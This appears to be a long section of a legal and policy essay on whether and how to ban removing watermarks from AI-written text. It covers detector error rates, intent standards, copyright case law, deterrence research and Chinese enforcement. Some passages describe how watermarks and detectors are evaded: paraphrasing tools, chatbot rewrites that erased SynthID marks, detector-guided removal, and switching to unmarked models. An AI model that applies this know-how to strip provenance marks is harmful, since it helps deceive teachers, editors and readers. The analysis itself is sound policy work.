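False-positive rates rise when a person submits several texts and one flag is enough to raise suspicion. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied applicants to an American master's programme, who each submitted about five essays. Among those who applied before they could have used ChatGPT, Pangram wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.3% of applicants, and GPTZero did so for 0.8%. Those figures count only clear "AI" verdicts, and treating "mixed" verdicts as proof of AI use produced many more errors.

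Pangram itself reports no false positives in 25,996 student essays. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) distrusts such results because a perfect score often means that something went wrong in the test, such as the test essays also being in the training data. She adds that a single "accuracy" figure combines two different errors, missing AI text and accusing a human. The independent tests also found very few false alarms, which answers part of her objection, but they don't show that a flag on a particular text is right.

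Two cases from 2026 show that a single flag can be wrong or fail to settle a dispute. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer reports that Pangram rated a 300-word section of his essay fully AI-written and the whole 5,000-word essay, including that section, fully human, both with high confidence. He says he wrote all of it. In October, The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged nearly all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza denied using AI and suggested that detection technology was biased (Mutsaka, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, 2026). The prize's own review found "no evidence" of generative AI use and confirmed him as the winner (Brittle Paper, *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner*, 2026).

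Detectors miss more AI text when the user puts more effort into the prompt. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models first read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Pangram missed a quarter of the imitated scientific writing. Language also affects detection. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 29% of a set of non-English AI texts, most of them from 2023-era models.

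The most relevant test for a removal ban is whether detectors can still identify AI text after a rewriting tool has altered it, and the results conflict. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the detector Pangram held up well against one such tool. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of AI-written versions of academic abstracts after the researchers ran them through another tool, Undetectable AI. The researchers did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense, so some may have been useless to a real cheat.

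If the 40 students in the example had used a tool that effective, the style-based detector would have flagged fewer than two of their essays, out of about 116 flagged in all. A flagged essay would then be less likely to have had a watermark removed than an unmarked essay picked at random. Mowshowitz expects a tool that only scrambles small word choices to leave the AI style intact. In that case, the 90% figure might be about right. An investigator who doesn't know which tool a student used can't know which calculation applies.

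Detectors can also flag text that a person wrote and AI only polished. Karr and colleagues also had Google's Gemini polish existing abstracts, including some from 2013–15. Pangram flagged 64–80% of the polished versions and GPTZero 38–49%, though neither flagged any of the 2013–15 originals. The prompt asked for better prose, not just corrected grammar, so these flags do reflect real AI involvement. But a flag can't show whether a student had a model tidy her own argument or write the whole essay.

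A second detector may not settle whether a text is AI-written. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero judged 108 of 500 articles to be human that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI. Experienced readers are less reliable than the software. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge a set of essays, half of them probably AI-written. Given a random AI essay and a random human one, the officers' ratings would have ranked the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

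### What provider logs can add

A provider's log of its model's output could supply the earlier, watermarked copy that an investigator needs. The EU's Code of Practice makes such logging optional. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest that logging may suit text in particular, but they don't accept it as a substitute for marking.

The Code allows a signatory to log only outputs for this purpose, and it creates no general commitment to retain users' prompts. Users must be able to see the logging policy and control what the signatory logs, how it stores the data and for how long. The signatory must limit retention, delete the outputs securely once they have served their purpose, and respect the protection of journalists' sources.

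These limits protect millions of people who have done nothing wrong, but they also weaken the log as evidence. Someone who plans to hide the origin of a text can use the same privacy controls as everyone else. By the time a complaint arrives, the company may have deleted the passage. If the log records only outputs, it may show that the model wrote the passage but not who asked for it. China requires logs to be kept for six months when text is supplied without a visible label, which gives investigators more time.

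If the text was thoroughly rewritten, searching even a complete log for the published wording would find little. An investigator would have to compare the order of the argument, the examples and the mistakes. An invented reference that appears in both the logged and published texts would be strong evidence of copying.

The user's own chat history is often easier to obtain. It usually contains the prompts and the answers, and it may include a request to rewrite a passage so that detectors would miss it.

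### Where proof is realistic

An employer is well placed to investigate because it often controls the AI account, the document system and the laptop. It may also have version histories, expense claims for a rewriting tool, and other employees who saw the first draft. But it may not have access to the watermark detector. The access Anthropic gives some businesses may not cover an inquiry into an employee's conduct, so the employer might need an outside expert.

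Universities can apply to use Anthropic's detector, and they can also ask a student to produce drafts and explain the work. Karr and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence, along with revision histories and any AI use that the student disclosed, and say that a detector score should never be the only evidence. A university can't normally compel a provider to hand over a student's chats, but it may not need to prove removal. If its rules forbid AI-written essays, evidence that the student submitted one is enough, and charging the student separately with removing the watermark would give the university more to prove.

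Lawsuits offer the strongest powers for uncovering a removal. Courts in many countries can order the parties to disclose relevant documents, and some can order outsiders such as an AI provider or a payment company to do so. Witnesses testify under oath. A publisher suing a freelancer over a contract that promised human writing might obtain the chat history, the invoice for a removal tool and the emails about it. Few people would pay for a lawsuit over a missing watermark alone, so removal would mostly come to light during a dispute about something else, such as copyright or consumer deception. Edwards also warns that judges in lower courts often lack both the training and the budget for such forensic evidence.

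Removal is hardest to discover in anonymous posts. A fake product review is usually too short for a reliable watermark test, and Visokay and colleagues left standalone posts and reviews out of their study because style-based detectors are unreliable on very short passages. The investigator has no drafts and no named author to question. A platform's records might lead to an account, but Edwards notes that people often take out new subscriptions and hide their real identities. Hardly any authority would start such an inquiry over a single review. A company that pays staff to post thousands of fake reviews is easier to catch, because it leaves invoices and written instructions, and its former employees may talk.

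## Proving that a mark was removed with ill intent

Suppose an investigator has found the freelance health writer's marked draft, the unmarked article and the edit history that connects them. The investigator can use these to prove that she changed the words and that the watermark disappeared, but may not be able to prove that she meant to remove it. A removal ban has to depend on intent, because an editor who tightens a chatbot's prose can destroy its watermark as thoroughly as someone who sets out to remove it.

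A law could penalise anyone who removes a watermark, regardless of intent. Lawyers call this strict liability. Many countries treat speeding this way, but a driver can check a speedometer, whereas a copy editor can't see a text watermark and usually has no detector. The only safe course for the editor would be not to edit the text.

### Four standards of intent

A ban could require only that the removal be intentional, as the EU's Code of Practice does for metadata. That standard works badly for text, because translators intentionally replace every word, and those who know how watermarks work know that this removes the mark. Some legal systems treat a result as intended if the person knew it was practically certain to follow. Under that rule, a translator would be breaking the law if she had read Anthropic's explanation of its watermark, but not if she hadn't. Legislators who chose this standard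 would have to specify that the person's purpose must be to remove the mark.

A ban based on purpose alone still covers people who deceive nobody, such as researchers who remove watermarks to learn how to defend them. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic of removal, calls this research "obviously fine". A ban can exclude these researchers by requiring that the person know the removal will mislead a reader about where the text came from. The proposed COPIED Act combines knowledge and deception in much this way, but only in commerce.

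China's labelling measures use malice as a standard but do not define it, and the word has several meanings in other legal systems. In American libel law, "actual malice" means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is true, and does not require hostility. In other contexts, malice means spite or a wish to injure. A student who disguises an essay to pass a course wishes nobody harm, so a ban that required spite would not cover her, but one that required only dishonesty might.

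Intent to defraud is the most demanding of these standards. It generally means deceiving someone to gain something, typically money or property, or to cause them a loss. This standard would pose little risk to honest editors, but it leaves out a lot of deception that people want to stop, such as a fake eyewitness account posted to sway an election. People who do act with intent to defraud have often already broken fraud law.

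### How American courts apply a removal ban

American courts have years of experience with a removal ban that requires knowledge. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law, protects "copyright management information", such as a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms of use. Under govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a person who removes this information breaks the law only if they do so intentionally and know that the removal will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. In a civil suit, reasonable grounds to know are enough instead of actual knowledge. The section also covers people who distribute a work knowing that someone else has removed the information.

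Suppose a picture agency crops a photographer's name out of an image and sells the image to a magazine as its own. The agency removed the name on purpose and almost certainly knew that the magazine would print the picture without the photographer's permission. A designer who crops the same image to fit a page may remove the name just as deliberately but have no reason to expect anyone to infringe the copyright.

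Congress set a stricter standard for attaching false information, which is unlawful only if the person acts "with the intent" to aid or hide infringement. For removal, the plaintiff has to prove only what the defendant knew or should have known, not what the defendant wanted.

Even that can be hard to prove, as *Stevens v. CoreLogic* showed in 2018. Professional photographers had licensed pictures of houses to estate agents, who uploaded them to property-listing services through CoreLogic's software. The photographers alleged that the software dropped the files' metadata during processing. The files also contained invisible watermarks, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright case*.

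The photographers argued that somebody might now use their pictures undetected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, replied that this was merely "a general possibility that exists whenever CMI is removed" (CMI is copyright management information). CDAS's *Curb Appeal*, a law firm's account of the ruling, explains that plaintiffs must point to identifiable infringements and show that the defendant was aware of the probable effect, for instance because it knew of a pattern of such conduct. According to the court's summary, which Justia reproduces in *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc.* (2018), they need evidence that infringement was "likely, albeit not certain". The photographers had no such evidence, and because they had never used the metadata to find infringers themselves, it was harder for them to argue that removing it had helped anyone infringe.

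If courts read a watermark removal ban this way, a prosecutor would have to name a reader or group of readers whom the removal was likely to deceive, not just show that unmarked text might deceive somebody one day. The photographers' unused metadata also suggests a defence. Few teachers, editors or ordinary readers can now run a watermark detector, so a defendant could say that the removal deceived nobody because nobody would have found the mark. That defence will weaken if the companies open their detectors to the public.

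### Section 1202 claims against AI developers

Programmers, news publishers and artists have all accused AI developers of removing copyright information. None of the cases described here has yet ended in a finding of liability.

The most important ruling so far concerns GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code. Programmers who had published code under licences requiring credit alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced it almost verbatim without their names or licence terms. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of this claim. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never contained the names or licence terms, rather than removing them from copies of existing works. The court declined to consider the programmers' other theory, about what happened to their code as it was fed into the model, because they had forfeited it.

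CCIA, an industry group, and EFF had both filed briefs against the programmers' reading of the law, and both welcomed the result. EFF's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) described the suit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges, however, that close similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information.

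The court's distinction would complicate a ban on removing text watermarks. Many removal tools generate a paraphrase, and the original answer stays in the user's chat history with its watermark intact. A defendant could argue that the paraphrase is a new text that never carried the mark, so nobody removed anything. Legislators could close this gap by defining removal to include rewriting. But then almost every editor would commit the physical act that the ban describes, and only their state of mind would separate lawful editing from an offence.

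News publishers have focused on how OpenAI prepared its training data, and early decisions conflicted over whether they could sue. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed a suit by Raw Story and AlterNet because she found no harm concrete enough for a federal court to hear. Judge Jed Rakoff reached the opposite conclusion in a similar suit by The Intercept, holding that the alleged injury resembled harms copyright law has long recognised (Loeb & Loeb, 2025).

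On 4 December 2026 the appeals court for the Second Circuit revived Raw Story's suit against OpenAI. According to Raw Story (2026), the plaintiff's own account of the case, the judges found that the publisher had plausibly established its right to sue and should have a chance to amend its complaint. Raw Story alleges that OpenAI extracted the text of its articles and intentionally left out titles, authors' names and other copyright information. The court did not decide whether OpenAI did so, or what it knew. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that, in a separate case, a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed copyright information from training images, but allowed the artist to try again.

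Plaintiffs keep trying partly because they can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proving a financial loss. If a court counted 1,000 articles as 1,000 violations, the total would be between $2.5 million and $25 million. The court may triple an award against someone who violates the section again within three years of losing an earlier case.

### Text with no human author

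Section 1202 probably doesn't ban the removal of AI watermarks, but it is a useful model for a law that would. Its list of protected information covers titles, authors, owners and terms of use, and does not mention whether a machine produced the work. Courts have accepted some digital watermarks as copyright management information, but those watermarks identified a protected work or its owner. Claude's text watermark indicates only that Claude processed the words.

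The required link to infringement is a bigger obstacle. American copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), a federal court refused copyright for an image that its owner said a computer algorithm had created autonomously, and an appeals court agreed in 2025. If nobody owns copyright in a chatbot's essay, copying the essay isn't infringement, so removing its watermark can't conceal infringement of that essay.

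Human involvement in the writing doesn't help much either. Someone who substantially rewrites an AI-generated essay may own copyright in her own contribution, but section 1202 only forbids removal without the authority of the copyright owner or the law, and she would be that owner. The section could still apply if somebody else removed her name and republished the essay. That would protect her as an author, but it wouldn't help readers learn whether AI wrote the text.

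*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies on July 21, 2023*, a 2024 comment in the Harvard Law Review, suggested that if AI companies received copyright in their models' output by default, their watermarks could count as signs of ownership, and the companies would have a financial reason to maintain them. The comment conceded that this might reward the companies for their users' creative work. It would also require changing the law on human authorship, and courts have since moved in the opposite direction. A legislature that wants to protect AI marks would do better to copy section 1202's mental-state test, replacing infringement with deception.

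### Whether removal is itself evidence of guilt

Mowshowitz thinks intent would rarely be in doubt. He calls removing a watermark "clear consciousness of guilt" and considers it far worse than the original use of AI. A student who submits a chatbot's essay unchanged might claim to have misunderstood the rules, but one who first runs it through a removal tool has taken an extra step that makes little sense unless she expected trouble. Edwards's remark that such a tool would be "quite a smoking gun" is based on the same reasoning.

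The argument applies to the use of removal tools, not to every lost watermark. Mowshowitz himself is delighted when people remove a watermark by rewriting the whole text in their own words. Even when someone uses a tool, the strength of the evidence depends on how often people without ill intent use such tools, and there are several lawful reasons to use one.

Some people may remove a watermark to protect their privacy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's watermarks don't identify the user, but the use of AI can itself be private. An employee with dyslexia, for example, may not want colleagues to know that Claude rewrites her emails. A broadly worded ban on deceptive removal would cover her because she is hiding something from them. A better ban would apply only if the deception mattered to someone's decision, such as what grade to give a student or whether to buy a product or publish an article.

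Other people fear a false accusation. Edwards describes small businesses and fiction writers who worry that readers will take a Claude watermark to mean that Claude wrote everything. The fear is reasonable when the model only translated or polished a person's own text. A novelist who removes the mark from a proofread chapter is trying to keep readers from thinking Claude wrote it, although she also hides that she used Claude. That explanation would be less convincing if Claude had drafted the chapter. Removing the mark would do little for writers whose natural style sets off a detector such as Pangram, which doesn't look for watermarks.

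Some people simply object to the mark. Guillaume Meyer, who released the removal tool that Edwards discusses, says he dislikes Anthropic's method and doesn't want to enable fraud or hide copyright infringement. (He is not the Kevin Meyer who corrects his English with Claude's help.) Mowshowitz quotes a user, Eleanor Berger, who isn't worried about the watermark's effects but rejects any change that doesn't serve her needs in a product she pays for. Mowshowitz suspects that many other objectors really want to pass off AI writing as their own, sometimes without fully admitting it to themselves.

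A court would not have to decide why people in general remove watermarks, because a lawful motive doesn't exclude an intent to deceive. Someone can object to watermarks on principle, remove one from an essay and then tell a teacher that no AI was involved. What the person told the reader is usually better evidence of intent than the use of a removal tool. An author who opens the article with a note that AI helped write it was probably not trying to hide that. If the author signed a declaration that the work was entirely human, using the tool makes it much harder to believe that the declaration was an honest mistake.

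### What courts infer from destroyed evidence

In American trials, prosecutors may already use flight, false alibis, and hidden or destroyed evidence as signs of a guilty mind, though jurors can accept an innocent explanation.

In US federal civil cases, a missing electronic record isn't automatically a "smoking gun". Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have kept electronic records for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair that harm. But the judge may presume that the records were unfavourable, or tell jurors to do so, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. The court therefore uses a proven intent to infer what the records probably contained, whereas a prosecutor who relied on a missing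 watermark would be inferring the intent from the loss.

Judges infer ill intent from the circumstances. If a manager deletes one damaging email chain the day after a lawsuit arrives, leaves the rest of the mailbox alone and then lies about it, that is strong evidence of intent. An automatic system that clears all mail after 90 days does not suggest intent. The same distinctions would help with watermarks. Suppose an editor asks a freelancer whether she used AI, and within the hour she runs that one article through a removal tool and answers no. Her timing and her answer are much stronger evidence of intent than the missing mark. Another freelancer who has put every draft through the same paraphrasing software for years could plausibly say that she uses it because she likes the style.

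### What a rebuttable presumption would change

Legislators could make intent easier to prove with a rebuttable presumption. Once the accuser proves a specified fact, such as the use of a dedicated removal tool, the court assumes ill intent unless the accused rebuts that assumption. In a weaker version, the accused only has to offer some evidence of a lawful reason, and the accuser must then prove intent in the usual way. In a stronger version, the accused has to prove the lawful reason.

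To illustrate the stronger version with invented numbers, suppose 100 people use a removal tool, 80 to deceive someone and 20 for lawful reasons. Without a presumption, investigators find enough further evidence against 40 of the 80. With one, they succeed against all 80, because none of them can prove a lawful reason. But perhaps only half of the other 20 kept proof of theirs. The presumption would then penalise twice as many deceivers, along with 10 people who deceived nobody.

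A missing watermark would be a far worse trigger than a tool. In the earlier example of a university with 800 unmarked essays, 600 came from students who had used no AI, and each of them would have to explain why their essay had no watermark. Edwards warns against treating the presence or absence of a watermark as "presumptive evidence" that a text is deceptive. She compares watermarks to vehicle registration, which is a useful starting point for an inquiry even though the registered keeper may not have been driving.

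Criminal law limits presumptions further. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors might have taken this to mean that the defendant had to disprove intent. American jurors could still infer ill intent from the use of a removal tool, but a judge couldn't require them to. The European Court of Human Rights accepts presumptions in criminal cases if they stay within reasonable limits and leave the accused a real defence.

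Section 1203 of US copyright law, which sets the damages for section 1202, shifts the burden of proof at a safer point, after the plaintiff has proved the violation, including what the defendant knew or had reason to know. The court may then reduce or cancel the damages if the defendant proves that it was not aware, and had no reason to believe, that its acts were a violation. The court must cancel them for nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions and public broadcasters that prove this. A watermark law could use the same arrangement. A confused user who couldn't prove good faith would then face a larger award but would not lose the case for that reason alone.

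Universities and employers can discipline people without meeting the criminal standard of proof. Mowshowitz thinks academia already demands too much proof of AI use when nobody is going to jail. His argument is somewhat persuasive when the penalty is a warning or having to redo an assignment. But expulsion can harm a student more than many fines would, and a panel that relies on a presumption should at least hear the student's explanation first.

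### A student, a novelist, a translator and a fraudster

The choice of standard matters most for people who are neither clearly cheating nor clearly editing innocently. In the table, "intentional removal" means that the person's purpose was to remove the mark.

| Person | Intentional removal | Knowledge that removal will deceive | Malice | Intent to defraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who puts a chatbot's essay through a removal tool | Yes | Yes, if the course forbids AI | Only if dishonesty is enough | Doubtful, unless money is at stake |
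| Novelist who rewrites an AI draft | No | No | No | No |
| Translator whose work erases the mark | No | No, unless she knows of a client's plan | No | No |
| Fraudster who strips marks from fake testimonials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The student submits the essay to a course that forbids AI writing. She used the tool so that her teacher would not find the mark, and the teacher will grade the essay believing she wrote it. That satisfies both the knowledge standard and the requirement in *Stevens* of an identifiable effect, since the teacher, the essay and the deadline are all known. Intent to defraud is harder to prove because a grade isn't money, though a scholarship that depended on the grade might change that. If she had written the essay herself and the course allowed Claude to correct her grammar, her use of the same tool would prove much less.

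A novelist asks Claude for a first draft of a chapter, then spends three weeks rewriting every sentence because she finds the prose flat. She knows the watermark won't survive and doesn't care. She would have removed the mark intentionally if intent only required foreseeing a practically certain result, which is a good reason for legislators to reject that loose reading. If she later tells her publisher that she never used AI, she is lying, but three weeks of revision are poor evidence that she rewrote the chapter so that she could tell that lie.

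Suppose a translator turns a watermarked German report into English without using AI. The watermark can't survive, however careful she is. Her client has told her in an email that the English version must "pass as human" for a competition that bans AI. If a ban on removing watermarks copied section 1202's civil test and accepted reasonable grounds to know, this email might be enough to make her liable. If the ban required actual knowledge, she could say she took the email as a request for natural English. The wider test would catch more people who help dishonest clients, but it would also require honest translators to read their clients' emails with suspicion.

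The fraudster sells a useless supplement with 500 testimonials from invented patients. He generates the testimonials with a chatbot, combines them into long web pages and runs the pages through a removal tool. His conduct meets all four standards, but they add little because the invented patients and the customers' payments already support a fraud case. His use of the tool would be further evidence in that case that he knew the testimonials were fake. If he used an open-weight model that adds no watermark, prosecutors could not charge him with removal but could still charge him with fraud.

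## Whether the threat of a penalty changes behaviour

A removal ban could succeed with very few convictions, because its main purpose is to stop people from trying. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of that choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. In a simple form of his model, a person breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the probability of punishment, p, times its cost to that person, C:

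gain > p × C

Suppose a removal ban carries a $5,000 fine and one remover in 10,000 has to pay it. The expected cost of removing a watermark is 50 cents, which few people would notice. If one in 100 has to pay, the expected cost is $50. Some people would lose more than the fine. For a journalist who would also lose a career worth $50,000 to her, a one in 100 chance of that loss adds $500 to the expected cost.

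| What the offender would lose | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $5,000 fine | $0.50 | $5 | $50 |
| A career worth $50,000 | $5 | $50 | $500 |

The chance of a penalty, p, could be as low as one in 10,000 because several steps must all succeed. Somebody has to notice the removal, trace it to a person, prove ill intent and decide that the case is worth bringing. If each step succeeds one time in ten, p is one in 10,000. If each succeeds one time in three, p is one in 81, and the same fine deters more than a hundred times as strongly.

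Legislators might prefer to raise the fine, but its deterrent effect is limited by what offenders can pay. A $500,000 fine with a one in 10,000 chance of punishment has an expected cost of $50, and Becker pointed out that large fines cost the state less than more police and courts. But a student can't pay $500,000, so she can lose only what she owns. Judges might also hesitate to ruin someone for hiding the use of a chatbot, which would further reduce the chance of punishment. Becker's analysis also implied that offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the odds of punishment than to its size.

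Much of the deterrent in the table exists without a removal ban, because an editor who discovers that the journalist passed off AI text as her own can already dismiss her. If the chance of discovery is one in 100, the ban adds an expected fine of $50 to an expected loss of $500 from dismissal. It would add more if it also made discovery more likely, for example by letting a regulator demand chat histories.

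### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found much better evidence that the chance of being caught deters people than that longer sentences do.

After a bomb destroyed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. It chose those streets because of the terrorist threat, not because of car theft, so Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky could measure the effect of the police on theft by comparing these streets with similar ones that had no guards. Car thefts fell by about three-quarters on the guarded blocks and hardly changed one or two blocks away.

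The evidence that harsher penalties deter is weaker. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young offenders in Florida and found that offending barely fell when they turned 18, the age at which adult courts take over and sentences become much harsher. But a California study found that people with two serious convictions, who faced 25 years to life for a third, had about a fifth fewer arrests than people who had been tried for two such crimes but convicted of only one. Legislatures are unlikely to threaten a comparable penalty for removing a watermark.

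Even when punishment is certain, it doesn't always deter crime. In a Hawaiian experiment, judges jailed probationers briefly but promptly whenever they failed a drug test, and those probationers were less than half as likely as others to be arrested for a new crime. A later trial of the same approach at four sites elsewhere in the United States found no overall reduction in arrests.

People also have to know about the risk of being punished. Gary Kleck and colleagues (2005) interviewed about 1,500 residents of large American counties and found almost no relation between their estimates of punishment rates and the actual rates. A regulator that doubled the share of watermark removers it penalised might therefore not change behaviour unless people heard about it.

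Most of this research concerns street crime, where the sight of a police officer serves as a warning. Illegal file-sharing is a closer match for watermark removal, because it takes little effort, happens at home and looks harmless to many who do it. In April 2009 Sweden began letting copyright holders obtain the identities of suspected file-sharers from internet providers through the courts. *Piracy and music sales* (Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with its neighbours and found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. The effects then almost disappeared, which the paper attributed to weak enforcement.

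A removal ban might follow the same course. Users would hear about the new law and hold back, then start removing watermarks again after a few months, when they noticed that nobody they knew had been punished. A regulator looking for removed watermarks would also have no equivalent of the list of internet addresses that the Swedish copyright holders started with.

### Obeying a rule because it seems right

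Becker's model leaves out people who obey a law even when they could safely break it. The psychologist Tom Tyler studied them in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. He also asked how likely they thought they were to be caught, whether they thought the conduct was wrong, and whether they felt obliged to obey the authorities.

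People who thought an offence was morally wrong were the least likely to admit committing it. People who saw the authorities as legitimate also reported fewer offences, even after Tyler controlled for their other views and their fear of punishment. Fear of punishment had much less influence than either of these beliefs.

The respondents reported their own behaviour, and people who like to appear law-abiding may overstate both their respect for the law and their compliance with it. Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research in 2017 and found a consistent link between legitimacy and compliance, but not enough evidence that authorities can increase compliance by making themselves seem more legitimate.

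If Tyler is right, a removal ban will work better when it forbids something people already think is wrong. Most people would probably agree that a student shouldn't lie to a teacher about who wrote an essay, but fewer would object to changing words in a document on their own computer. Eleanor Berger, who objects to watermarks in a product she pays for, compares them to DRM, the digital locks that restrict copying of games and music. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because DRM makes a product worse and a text watermark doesn't. He may be right about the product, but a ban's legitimacy depends on what users believe, and many of them evidently share Berger's view.

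A ban limited to deception could draw on the common belief that lying is wrong. A ban on every intentional removal would depend more on fear of the penalty, which the Swedish figures suggest can fade quickly.

### Who might change their behaviour

A ban would affect users differently depending on how much they want to remove the mark.

Most people who use AI to write probably never think about removing a watermark, as Edwards expects. Removing one takes more effort than they care to spend, and they aren't tempted to try, so a penalty doesn't change their behaviour. They will still destroy watermarks when they edit the text, but a penalty can't deter them from something they don't know they are doing.

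Opportunists would remove a watermark if doing so carried no risk. They might be students short of time, freelancers whose clients refuse AI text, or employees whose managers expect original work. A ban could influence this group most, because their gains are modest and many have something to lose.

Suppose a freelancer would gain $30 by hiding that a chatbot wrote an article, and removing the watermark takes $5 worth of her time. Without a ban, her net gain is $25. A one in 10,000 chance of a $5,000 fine reduces her expected gain to $24.50, so she still removes the watermark. If the chance is one in 100, she would expect to lose $25, so she leaves the watermark in or writes the article herself.

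The $5 of effort matters more than the weak ban in that example, and Mowshowitz thinks effort is usually enough. His evidence is that hardly anyone keeps revising an AI text until it passes Pangram, and that people instead submit it unchanged and get caught.

That observation leaves out anybody who revised a text until Pangram passed it, because the text would seem human-written and Mowshowitz would never hear of them. The people he sees getting caught either didn't try this or tried and failed. Some of them may not have known about Pangram, or may not have expected anyone to check. They might behave differently if their university announced that it tested every essay.

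Removing a watermark can also take very little effort. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) had a small Google model answer five prompts with the SynthID-Text watermark, then asked GPT-4o to paraphrase and summarise each answer. The detector found the watermark in four of the five originals and in none of the ten rewrites. The test was tiny, and even the original answers scored barely above the detection threshold, so a stronger detector might have caught some of the rewrites. But the rewriting required only a request to another chatbot, without any special tool or technical knowledge.

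An opportunist usually can't tell whether the rewriting worked. Mowshowitz points out that a removal tool with access to a detector has "an answer key" and can keep scrambling words until the mark disappears. As long as Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their detectors, a user has to trust the tool's seller that the mark is gone. Opening the detectors to everyone would let more teachers and editors find watermarks, but it would also let removers check their work. Nemecek and colleagues suggest limiting how often anyone can query a detector, which would hinder automated tools more than a teacher checking a few essays.

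A ban could also indirectly increase the effort needed to remove a watermark. If online shops stopped selling removal tools and video sites took down tutorials, opportunists would have to search longer, although general chatbots would still paraphrase text on request.

### Switching to a model without a watermark

Determined deceivers, such as fraudsters and organised propagandists, expect to gain enough that they will accept both the effort and the risk of removing a watermark. They can also avoid having to remove one by using a model that doesn't watermark its text or, as Mowshowitz notes, one that nobody is likely to check for.

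Deceivers can use an unmarked model instead, which limits how much a removal ban can deter them, however large the fine. Suppose a deceiver can remove a watermark from an article for $2 of effort, or produce an unmarked article of similar quality for $10. Without a ban, removal is cheaper. A ban with an expected penalty of $50 would raise the cost of removal to $52, so the deceiver would switch to the unmarked model and pay $10. The ban would raise the cost of deception by only $8, and a larger fine would not raise it further.

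Switching to a model that doesn't watermark its output takes less time and money per text when someone generates many texts. A student who wants one unmarked essay might spend an evening installing an open-weight model, then find that it writes worse than Claude. A company that spends $1,000 on the same setup and generates 10,000 fake reviews pays ten cents for each. A ban on removing watermarks therefore affects large-scale deceivers least, although their staff and invoices make them easier to investigate for fraud.

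Switching also leaves less evidence, because investigators have no marked draft or payment to a removal service to find. A ban therefore gives careful deceivers another reason to switch.

Honest users may also switch to models that don't watermark their output. Berger says open models attract her more as companies alter a model's output for purposes other than hers. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the first companies to adopt watermarks risk losing customers to competitors that don't, especially if people associate the marks with moderation or copyright enforcement. A penalty for removing the mark could strengthen that association. Governments can reduce the problem by requiring every provider to mark its output, as the EU does.

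### Enforcement in China

China bans malicious removal and regularly publishes enforcement reports. Nearly all the cases it has publicised involve people or companies that failed to add a label, or content that was harmful in some other way.

On 12 February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) describes this as the first major enforcement action disclosed since labelling became mandatory.

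The regulator published examples but didn't say how many of those accounts had removed a mark. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reproduces five groups of them. Four concern unlabelled or deceptive content, such as a video of a dog saving a baby at a railway station, cloned voices of celebrities, pictures of fires that never happened, and violent versions of children's cartoons. The fifth concerns the removal of marks. Two accounts on the social network Xiaohongshu had posted tutorials or software for removing them, including a "magic tool" for images made with the chatbot Doubao, and two online shops had sold similar tutorials, software and services. The platforms penalised the accounts and took the products off sale.

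In April the regulator penalised three services, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for failing to label AI content clearly (TechNode, *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content*, 2026). It warned them and ordered them to correct the problem. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the regulator also penalised the individuals responsible. Neither report mentions a fine or the removal of an existing mark.

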